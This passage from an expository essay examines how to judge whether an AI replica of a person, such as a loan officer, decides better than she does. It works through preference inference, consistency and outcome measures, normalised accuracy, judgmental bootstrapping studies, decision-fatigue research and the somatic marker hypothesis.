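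None of this affects a replica that only copies the officer. If the bank wants the replica to decide at five o'clock as the officer does at five o'clock, it needs only π. The difficulty arises as soon as the replica corrects one of the officer's decisions.

### What an assumption about error adds

A builder who assumes something about how people go wrong can learn more from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) works this out for imaginary people choosing where to eat in a town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café, which takes her past a doughnut shop, where she stops and eats doughnuts. She should have gone to the other branch, which was nearer, if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and kept walking if she wanted the café, so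 neither preference explains her route unless something changed on the way.

Evans and colleagues' explanation is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people multiply the value of something d steps in the future by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k is how strongly they discount. Take k = 1 and let each step be a day. A payment of $110 tomorrow is then worth 110/2 = 55 to Alice now, so she would rather have $100 today. A month ahead her preference is the other way round, because $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, while $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. When the thirtieth day arrives she will change her mind and take the $100. Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does now. Beth, whose tastes are similar, is "sophisticated": she foresees the temptation and walks the long way round to avoid it.

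Their program runs this reasoning backwards. It considers a large number of possible agents, which differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which shops are open, how strongly they discount, whether they foresee it, and how often they act at random. For each one it calculates how likely that agent would have been to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes's rule:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) · P(agent)

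In one case, the agent makes three trips and eats doughnuts on two of them, yet the program assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as a random mistake. Evans and colleagues showed people the three trips, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café.

So one assumption about error was enough to overturn a simple count of choices, but a probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds. It rises if the program is set to treat random slips as rare from the start. The program can also account only for errors its makers thought of. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's long detour might mean that she was avoiding doughnuts, or that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The program can compare these two explanations because Evans and colleagues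 included false beliefs, but it could not have inferred that she was avoiding a former colleague.

Evans and colleagues decided that discounting is an error before the program analysed any choices. Their model defines the agent's preferred meal as the one with the greater total benefit, counting the benefit that comes after eating as fully as the pleasure of the moment. Someone who thinks a doughnut is simply worth more when it is in front of you could accept the same mathematics and say that the agent chose the meal it preferred on all three trips.

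A daily smoker who wishes to quit, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, is easy to predict, but it is also easy to misread what she wants. A replica's high fidelity is therefore not evidence that its builder has separated a person's wants from her errors.

A builder could model the loan officer's decisions as depending on the file and the time of day. With enough decisions, the builder could estimate how much the time of day affects them. Removing that effect is a separate choice, like setting the patient's loss aversion to 1 in preference purification. The data can't justify that choice, though the officer herself probably could.

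### Consistency

Anyone who claims that a replica makes better decisions has to say what standard they are using. The five main candidates are self-agreement, coherence, validity, endorsement, and welfare as judged by other people. Each can be measured, and a replica can do well on any one while doing badly on another.

Self-agreement is the easiest measure to compute. The officer decides the same files on two occasions, and the tester calculates the share on which her decisions match. The gap between the occasions has to be long enough for her to forget the files but short enough for her views to stay the same, because a genuine change of mind also lowers the score. People often score lower than they expect. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes criminal courts in which the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

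If the officer approves a certain type of file with probability q, and each decision is independent of the last, her expected self-agreement on that type is

q² + (1 − q)²

since she agrees with herself by approving twice or by refusing twice. If she approves 90% of the time, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

A rule that refuses everyone, or one that approves only applicants with even file numbers, agrees with itself every time. Self-agreement can also be high by chance. An officer who approved nine in ten applicants at random would also score 0.82. A tester should therefore compare the score with the one expected by chance from the officer's overall approval rate.

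Coherence concerns how decisions fit together. Suppose the officer would rather lend to Ann than to Ben, to Ben than to Cara, and to Cara than to Ann. These preferences form a cycle. If the bank has money for only one more loan, the winner will depend on the order in which she compares the files, which no applicant would consider fair. Ordinary approvals and refusals can't reveal a cycle, because she makes them one file at a time. The tester has to ask her to choose between applicants in pairs. For n applicants and every possible pair, the number of cycles of three is

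n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

where w is the number of comparisons that an applicant wins, and the sum runs over all the applicants. With five applicants there are ten groups of three. If the applicants win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, the sum is 6 + 3 = 9, which leaves one cycle, among the three weakest. If she chose at random, a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles.

A replica that scores each applicant and lends to the highest can't produce cycles. But it would be just as coherent if its ranking were reversed, so that the applicants most likely to default came first. The coherence standard also doesn't determine how to fix a cycle. Reversing any one of the officer's three preferences among Ann, Ben and Cara would remove the cycle, and each reversal would put a different applicant first.

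### Outcomes

Validity is the correlation between the officer's judgments and what turned out to be true, such as between her ratings of applicants and whether they repaid. A value of 1 means that her ratings track the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means that they are no guide. Research on expert judges has a standard formula, the lens model equation, for breaking this correlation into parts. Validity is incomplete as an overall measure because correlation ignores the general level of the ratings. An officer could rank applicants in exactly the right order of risk and still refuse twice as many as she should.

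A larger problem is that the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. They could observe new crimes only among the defendants the judges had released. This is usually called the selective labels problem, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that it affects both the training and the testing of a model.

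Suppose a loan officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of them repay. Her replica also approves 60, but only 50 of these are people she approved, and 47 of the 50 repaid. She refused the other ten, so whether they would have repaid is unknown. The replica's total therefore lies somewhere between 47 and 57, and it beats hers only if at least eight of the ten would have repaid. The 94% repayment rate among applicants whom both approved may not apply to these ten, because she may have refused them for reasons that the file does not contain, such as an applicant's inability to explain where his deposit came from. If so, they are worse risks than people with identical files whom she approved.

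Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem because chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and some judges release more defendants than others. A bank could do something similar by assigning loan applications to officers at random. Suppose a more generous colleague approves 80 in every 100, and the replica refuses the 20 of those 80 that it rates worst. That leaves 60 loans, as many as the officer grants, and the bank knows whether each was repaid. If more than 54 were, that is some evidence that the replica judges risk better than the officer. The comparison can't show whether the replica would find good borrowers whom both officers turn away.

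Even complete outcome data would show only which decisions were better on the outcomes measured. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a judge may care about more than the event the algorithm predicts, such as whether a crime is violent or whether the decisions worsen racial inequality. In the loan officer's case, default records don't measure mercy. If defaults were the only measure, refusing every applicant would score best, because no loans would be made and none could default.

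### Approval by the officer and by others

Endorsement is measured by asking the officer which decisions she prefers. The tester takes the files on which she and the replica disagree, shows her both decisions without saying which is whose, and records the share on which she prefers the replica's. Files on which they agree can't show which of them is better. Hiding the source is essential, because some people would defend any decision they knew to be their own and others would defer to any machine. It also helps to let her answer that neither decision is acceptable, or that both are.

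This comes closest to what a delegate owes the person it represents, but her answers can depend on how she is questioned as well as on how tired she is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the same puzzle that misled Savage. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. Other research found that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. The tester should therefore present the files in a new order when asking her again, and report how often her endorsements match.

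Endorsement also can't correct a mistake she can't see. If she wrongly believes that people who change jobs often are poor risks, she will confidently prefer her own refusals to the replica's approvals. Showing her the repayment figures first would help, but the tester would then be measuring what she thinks after being taught facts the tester chose.

Under the last standard, other people judge how good a decision is for someone, without her input. The tester first has to specify whom, since a refusal may be good for the bank, bad for the officer's reputation, and good for an applicant who couldn't have managed the debt. A panel then rates each pair of conflicting decisions, again without knowing who made which, and the tester compares the average ratings. This standard suits a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* used a language model in place of the panel.

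The result depends on the panel's values. Bankers would probably give most weight to repayment, and debt counsellors to hardship. A more diverse panel would not solve this, because people from different cultures explain and assess the same behaviour in systematically different ways, as Armstrong and Mindermann note from a comparison of Americans and Indians. Even a unanimous panel can overrule something that matters to the officer. She may not mind this in small matters, such as a replica declining a meeting on her behalf, but if a panel of strangers prefers a replica without her leniency, they have shown that they would rather deal with a different person.

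### Normalised accuracy

The figure that researchers quote most often for a replica measures fidelity, so strictly it is not a standard of better decisions at all. It nevertheless tends to suggest one, because it compares the replica with the person's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built the interview-based agents described earlier and gave them questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The agents matched people's answers 68.85% of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

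68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

A score of 1 means that the replica predicts a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them. Dividing the replica's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because a replica can't be expected to predict answers that vary at random. But a replica could predict the answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so it is a mistake to treat 1 as the maximum score.

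A replica without noise can. Suppose again that the officer approves a type of file 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, so that her self-agreement is 0.82. A replica that always approves such files agrees with her 0.90 of the time, and its normalised accuracy is

0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10

The reason is that when she is compared with herself, either decision may be one of her rare refusals, whereas only one of the two can be when she is compared with the replica. In general, a replica that always makes her more frequent decision scores

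q / (q² + (1 − q)²)

This equals 1 if she always decides the same way or decides by coin toss. In between, it peaks at 1.21, when she approves about 71% of the time.

So a score above 1 doesn't mean that the replica knows her better than she knows herself. It means only that the replica has less noise, and an obstinate rule can achieve that. A score of exactly 1 is harder to interpret. Imagine that she has a usual decision for every file and makes it 90% of the time, and that the replica makes her usual decision on nine-tenths of the files and the opposite on the rest. It then agrees with her

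0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 1.00, although it reverses her normal practice on one file in ten. A replica that copied her noise and made no systematic mistakes would get the same score.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, found the same flaw in how programs that mark essays are judged. Researchers often treat the agreement between two human markers as the highest a program could reach. Uto treats each mark as a true score plus random error, and defines the reliability of the marks, ρ, as the share of their variation that comes from the true scores. A program that gave every essay its true score would have a correlation of √ρ with a human marker's marks, while two equally reliable markers would have a correlation of only ρ with each other. If ρ is 0.81, these correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, a ratio of 1.11.

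Uto checked the argument by simulating 1,000 essays with marks from 0 to 10. With the noisiest markers, agreement between two markers was only 0.48 (1 is perfect), while a program that knew the true scores reached 0.80. Part of that gap arises because Uto compared the program with the average of the two markers, which is less noisy than either. With much more consistent markers, the figures were 0.985 and 0.990. The usual ceiling is therefore most misleading for people whose decisions vary a lot, who also stand to gain most from a noise-free replica.

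Language-model replicas do have less noise than people. In a revised version of their study, which used a newer model, Park and colleagues ran the interview-based simulations twice and got the same survey answer 96% of the time, against 80% for the people themselves. The revision also reports correlations that allow for noise on both sides. The formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

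corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(person's reliability × replica's reliability)

For Uto's perfect program this gives √ρ / √(ρ × 1) = 1, as it should. Park and colleagues note that plain accuracy has no such correction. For approvals and refusals, the remedy is to have the person decide each file several times, estimate how often she makes her usual decision, and use that rate as the ceiling.

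*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives partial credit for near misses. It scores each answer as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the width of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, whereas it would score 0 if only exact matches counted. A twin that answered 4 to every question on this scale would always score at least 0.5. An accuracy of 0.75 on this measure is therefore not comparable with an accuracy of 0.69 on Park and colleagues' survey questions.

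### A test with a hundred files

To see how the measures work together, suppose the officer decides 100 files that were not used to build her replica, then decides them again a month later. She makes the same decision both times on 80 files, which I will call settled, and changes her decision on the other 20. The replica decides each file once.

| | Replica matches her first decision | Replica departs from it | Total |
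|---|---|---|---|
| Settled files | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Unsettled files | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Her self-agreement of 0.80 measures only her own consistency. The replica's fidelity is 0.72, so its normalised accuracy is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, which a vendor might advertise as "90% as accurate as the officer herself".

The replica looks worse in the table. A replica with her settled views and no noise would match all 80 settled files. It would also match her first decision on about half of the unsettled ones, since any decision agrees with one of her two answers. It would therefore have about 90 matches and a normalised accuracy of about 1.13. This replica has 18 fewer matches, and the whole shortfall is on settled files, where it contradicts a decision she made the same way twice. Removing her noise can't explain most of these departures.

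Luck could explain a few of the 18 departures. Somebody who tosses a coin twice gets the same result half the time, so some files may look settled only because she happened to decide them the same way twice. In the most extreme case, 40 of the 100 files are pure coin tosses for her. She would then agree with herself on about 20 of them, and even a perfect replica would depart from her on about ten of those 20. If her wavering is spread evenly over all the files, the expected number of departures is only one or two. In both cases, 18 is too many for luck alone to explain, and a third round of decisions would show more clearly which files are settled.

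The tester now shows her both decisions, unlabelled, for each of the 18 files. She prefers the replica's on six and her own on 12. On the six, the replica arguably decided better than she did by her own standards. She may, for example, have overlooked a guarantor in two of them. On the 12, it misrepresented her. Normalised accuracy would be 0.90 whether she preferred the replica's decision on all 18 files or on none, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. The sample is small, though. If she had chosen at random, she would have picked the replica's decision six times or fewer in about one in eight such tests, so a bank should want several hundred files before relying on the proportion.

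Repayment records could help with some of the 18. If the replica would have refused a loan that the bank made, the bank can check whether the borrower repaid it, and so whether the replica's extra caution is justified. The bank can't check the replica's extra generosity in the same way, because there is usually no repayment record for an application she refused.

The last comparison looks at where the 12 rejected decisions came from. The tester gives the same files to the base model without any information about the officer, and it makes the same decision as the replica on nine of the 12. Most likely, the base model was filling gaps in her record. If the base model were tossing a coin, it would match nine or more of the 12 about once in 14 tests, so this result is a strong hint but not proof. The tester should run the same check on the six decisions she preferred. If the base model makes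 those too, the improvement is real but comes from general advice that any customer of the same model would have received.

On the remaining three files, the base model reaches the same decisions as the officer without any information about her. The replica had her whole record and got them wrong, so the builder should look for what in that record caused the errors.

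## Statistical models of expert judges

The test with a hundred files is imaginary, but psychologists have been comparing real judges with their replicas since the 1960s. Each replica is an equation of the kind Armstrong describes. An analyst fits it to a person's past ratings, then uses it to rate new cases in her place. Researchers call this judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampling method also called bootstrapping). The analyst never uses the real outcomes, so it may seem strange that the equation could be right more often than the person it copies.

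### Twenty-nine clinicians and their equations

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which served as the right answer.

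Goldberg fitted one equation to each psychologist's ratings. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the equations. Of the 29 equations, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they modelled, and the other four had correlations lower by 0.01 or less. To check that this didn't depend on testing the equations on the cases used to build them, Goldberg also built them on some of the patients and tested them on the rest. The equations were still more accurate in 86% of the comparisons when built on half of the patients, and in 72% when built on a tenth.

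The gain from replacing a psychologist with an equation fitted to their ratings is small compared with the differences between the psychologists. The best had a validity of 0.39 and the worst 0.14, and the worst one's equation reached only about 0.16. A hospital would have gained far more accuracy by copying its best psychologist than by removing the noise from an average one's ratings. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses. How closely a psychologist's ratings followed a linear equation was unrelated to how accurate they were.

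### Where the gain comes from

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats a person's judgments and the true outcomes as two functions of the same cues. The lens model equation splits the judge's validity into parts:

judge's validity = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ measures how well the best linear equation predicts the outcome from the cues.
- Rₛ measures how well a linear equation predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues.
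- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is high if the judge's weights work much as the right ones would.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

When the equation replaces the judge, it follows its own weights perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second term disappears:

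model's validity = G · Rₑ

Goldberg's averages for all 861 patients were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. For the typical psychologist this gives

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

which agrees with the observed 0.28 apart from rounding. For the equation it gives

0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31

Replacing a psychologist with her equation gains about 0.07 in accuracy, because the equation applies her weights consistently, but loses about 0.05 of real skill. The net gain is roughly 0.03, so an equation of this kind is more accurate than the psychologist even though it leaves out some of what she knows. A language model is not limited to adding up cues, so it could in principle keep more of that knowledge.

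The 0.77 may reflect complicated rules as well as noise. A psychologist who followed a complicated rule with perfect consistency would also have a low Rₛ, because a linear equation would fit her judgments badly. Goldberg blames boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction for clinicians' unreliability, but his analysis doesn't measure any of these.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. This time the equation did slightly worse than the averaged judgments it modelled, with a validity of 0.33 against 0.35. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual noise, which raised Rₛ to 0.89, and kept the insights that the psychologists shared, which raised C to 0.13. The equation therefore gained only about 0.04 in validity from perfect consistency and lost about 0.05 by leaving out those insights.

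The average of the 29 psychologists' judgments was also more accurate than the typical psychologist's equation. A hospital that cares only about accuracy and can get many opinions does better to average them than to use one psychologist's equation, though the average isn't a replica of any one person.

### Managers who follow their own rules

A few years before Goldberg, Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, had applied the same idea to factory managers' decisions about how much to produce and how many people to employ. He took the coefficients of his rules from the managers' own past decisions, whereas economists would normally have worked out the best rule from a model of the firm's costs. He tried the method on half a dozen cases.

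Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, summarises the theory behind this as the claim that managers decide well on average but erratically. Suppose the best output is 100 units in each of four months, and the cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size. A manager plans 90, 100, 110 and 120 units. Her average cost is

(10² + 0² + 10² + 20²) / 4 = 150

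Her average plan is 105. A rule that produced 105 every month would have a cost of only 5² = 25, because it would remove her variability and leave only her bias. The same method would do nothing for a manager who planned 130 units every month, because he is already perfectly consistent and his cost would stay at 30² = 900.

Kunreuther compared such a rule with an electronics firm's production plans. The rule did considerably better than the manager's initial plans, made when he had little information about future sales. This does not show that following a rule consistently is always better, because a manager who has just heard that a large customer is about to cancel has a good reason to depart from his usual rule.

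### How large and how reliable the gain is

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. People's judgments had an average validity of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the equations modelling those judgments. The 0.64 is probably slightly too high, because it was calculated as the product G · Rₑ rather than by testing the equations on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that only new cases provide a real test.

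The equations had a larger advantage when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, when the cues predicted the outcome well, and when the researchers gave the judges the cue values. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out these values themselves and 0.03 when they were given them, which suggests that judges who worked them out were using information missing from the researchers' equations. A loan officer who interviews her applicants is in that position, so a test that gave her only her files would unfairly favour an equation fitted to them.

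*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which people received feedback during the task, because people seldom get it at work. Across the remaining 52 tasks, replacing people's judgments with linear equations that modelled them raised validity by an average of 0.07. The equations did better than people in 42 of these tasks. They did no better than four weather forecasters on any of four tasks, and clearly worse than clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests.

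The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so an experienced judge may gain nothing. Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer another kind of interval, which mostly excludes zero, but it measures how much the true gain varies between tasks, not how uncertain the average is. They also repeated the analysis on a smaller set of tasks, with corrections for measurement error and similar distortions. The average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). Since the two analyses give different results for who benefits more, anyone who claims that an equation will improve on a particular expert should test it on that expert.

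In one test, Dawes recounts, Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, and the equations fitted to their judgments classified 43.3. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the equations. In Libby's analysis, 77% of the officers had done better than their equations, but after the rescaling, 72% of the equations did better than their officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so whether a replica did better than the officer it was modelled on depended on how the analyst had prepared the ratios. The simplest rule, which used only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified 48 firms correctly and did better than both the officers and their equations.

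### Random weights

Bowman and Goldberg shared Dawes's view that the equations distil a person's policy. In 1971 Dawes gave the example of someone who weighs applicants' qualifications correctly but suffers from fatigue, headaches and boredom. Dawes (1972) quoted this explanation and added "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered. If any sensible linear equation beats a human judge, an equation copied from the judge will beat her too, and its success won't show that her policy was any good. So he asked an assistant to build equations with random weights. For each task, they built 10,000 equations in which a computer drew the size of each weight and the researchers fixed only its sign, so that, for example, a higher exam score always counted in a student's favour. They also put all the cues on a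 common scale and tried giving each the same weight.

The table shows the average validities that Dawes reports.

| Task | Judges | Equations copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
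| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges and the equations that model them every time. They also beat random weights, because averaging all the random equations gives the equal-weight score, and an average of several scores that each correlate positively with an outcome correlates with it more strongly than the typical individual score does.

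The table allows an estimate of how much of the gain came from the judges' own policies. The clinicians' equations gained 0.03 over the clinicians, and random weights would have gained 0.02. In the three tasks about graduate students, the equations copied from the judges did worse than random ones, so the judges' particular weights added nothing there. The judge's figure for the teachers' ratings is uncertain because it is based on only 23 students. The judges' own weights were clearly worth copying only in the ellipse task, where they gained 0.05 and random weights gained nothing. People in that experiment learned the true value after each guess, so they had a chance to find good weights. The loan officer, by contrast, learns the outcomes of only the loans she approved, often years later.

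An equation built without the clinicians' ratings did almost as well as one modelled on them. This result counts against treating a replica's accuracy as a sign that it has captured the person's better self. Dawes was still reluctant to abandon the idea that an equation distils a person's expertise, and the ellipse task gives him some reason for that.

Weights matter so little because different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose one loan officer counts income twice as heavily as savings, and her colleague does the reverse. If both cues are on the same scale and have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between the two officers' scores is

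(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The correlation between the two officers' scores is 0.80 when income and savings are unrelated. It rises to 0.93 when the correlation between income and savings, r, is 0.5, which is more likely. An equation copied from one officer would therefore agree closely with her colleague's scores. In the 1972 paper, Dawes calls linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily to reveal how somebody thinks. A tester who wants to know whether a replica has captured this particular officer, rather than officers in general, should look at applicants with a high income and no savings, or the reverse. If r is −0.5, as it might be in a set of files chosen this way, the correlation between the two officers' scores falls to 0.50.

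A recent experiment also suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on the person. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to predict the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities around the world. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 predictions for a city. The curves were closer to the truth than the predictions, by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people who worked unaided and 0.63 degrees for people who could consult a model of an American city's weather. The average errors were 16.1 and 12.7 degrees, so these are gains of about 5%. There was no clear gain for cities in the United States. Replacing each estimate with the average of the same person's estimates for the months before and after worked about as well as the curves. Smoothing can't help someone who doesn't know that January is summer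 in Sydney, because the curve will still have the seasons reversed.

### What the judge contributes

Even when a model's weights are random, somebody has to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that experts are good at this and bad at combining the cues. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. An equation fitted to the overall ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put its gain over the doctors at −0.01. The doctors' expertise was in reading the slides, and a replica that receives the coded features from a person depends on that person's expertise for every new case.

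These studies are about prediction, but a loan officer's decisions also depend on what she wants. In a random-weight equation for loans, the sign of each cue would depend on how it predicts repayment, so a past bankruptcy would count against every applicant, even those she would treat leniently. That equation might well predict repayment better than she does, but it would represent her poorly. Her own equation would preserve her leniency, which is a reason to use her weights even if random ones are just as accurate. The finding that weights hardly affect accuracy therefore undermines the claim that her weights improve prediction, but whether they represent her faithfully has to be tested separately.

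### Whether fatigue matters

A regression removes inconsistency whatever its cause, so none of these studies shows that fatigue caused it. Research on decision fatigue addresses that question. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones builds up.

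The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. But the order of the cases wasn't random, as Declutter The Mind's *Decision Fatigue* points out. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard showed that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any hour, tended to come at the end of a session. Glöckner later used simulations to show that planning could also produce part of the pattern. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be refusals, even if nobody is tired or hungry. The study therefore can't show that a rested judge would have freed most of the people who were refused.

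Laboratory evidence has weakened too. Many experiments seemed to show that self-control runs down with use, an effect called ego depletion. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated one of these experiments with 2,141 participants. According to a blog post by the company Risely, the depleted group and the others differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. However, a short laboratory task is a poor model of fatigue late in a long shift.

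Studies of healthcare workers disagree about whether decision fatigue affects their choices. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. It found that the longer nurses had gone without a break, the more likely they were to refer callers to another health professional the same day, the safest choice. Lawrie, Powell and colleagues write in *Lengthy shifts and decision fatigue in out-of-hours primary care* (2025) that large observational studies have repeatedly found such changes in decisions. But a preregistered study by Andersson and colleagues (Communications Psychology, 2025) examined 231,076 triage calls to 174 nurses and found no evidence of decision fatigue.

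The study by Andersson and colleagues deserves the most weight here because it is by far the largest and the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. It doesn't settle the matter for other kinds of work, and the bank study described earlier did find that credit officers granted fewer requests around midday. A builder should first check whether an officer gets harder files later in the day, then look for late-day harshness in her records rather than assume it.

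Most of these studies test for a drift towards easier or safer decisions. A tired person could also become more erratic without drifting in any direction, and comparing averages would not reveal that. A replica would remove this extra inconsistency along with the other random variation in her decisions.

If the officer does drift, an ordinary regression removes less of the effect of her fatigue than it seems to. Suppose she rates applicants out of 100 and gives 10 points less in the afternoon, when she sees half of her files. If the morning and afternoon files are otherwise alike, an equation that leaves out the time of day will give every applicant 5 points less than she would in the morning. Validity can't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the general level of the ratings, but some applicants near the threshold will be refused loans that she would have approved in the morning. To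 copy her morning judgment, the analyst has to include the time of day when fitting the equation, then set it to morning for every new file.

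## Patients whose emotions no longer guide their choices

An equation that ignores the loan officer's moods may predict her decisions well, but we can't tell from its accuracy what her emotions contributed to them. Neurologists have more direct evidence from patients whose brain damage disturbed their emotions but left their intelligence intact. If emotion only interferes with judgment, these patients should make better decisions than other people and otherwise seem unchanged to those who know them.

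### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known modern patient in 1985 and called him EVR. He was a successful accountant. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. At 35 he had a brain tumour just above the eye sockets. The surgery to remove it damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

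*Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he afterwards went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt in a venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, because he discussed each one's seating plan and menu. His intelligence and memory were still above average. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) adds that his attention and even his knowledge of social situations were normal in laboratory tests. Later investigations found that he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotions and experiencing feelings.

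EVR looks like the reasoner a builder would get by removing emotion and leaving the intellect alone, and his practical decisions were ruinous. Since he could still say what a sensible person would do, a replica built from an interview with him might choose better business partners than he did. The replica would then be a poor copy of EVR, though perhaps a reasonably good one of the man he was before the operation.

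### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio thought that the emotional change had caused the bad decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily) describes how feelings normally help someone choose:

1. As she considers an option, her body reacts in a way that reflects her past experience of similar options. Her brain can also simulate this reaction without waiting for the body.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects the reaction to the option.
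3. The reaction marks the option as promising or dangerous, whether or not she notices it.
4. She drops the options that feel bad and reasons about the costs and benefits of the rest.

Without these markers, a person has to reason about every option, and choosing a restaurant could take hours. If the problem is too complicated to reason through, they may choose an option that other people would dismiss at once. On this view, the loan officer's unease about a file is part of how she judges it, and a builder who removed the unease would have to replace it.

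### Four decks of cards

To test the hypothesis, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some cards also lose money.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
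|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The experimenter tells players that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't tell them which ones or that the game will end after 100 cards.

In 1994 Bechara's group compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. EVR played several times without learning to prefer C and D.

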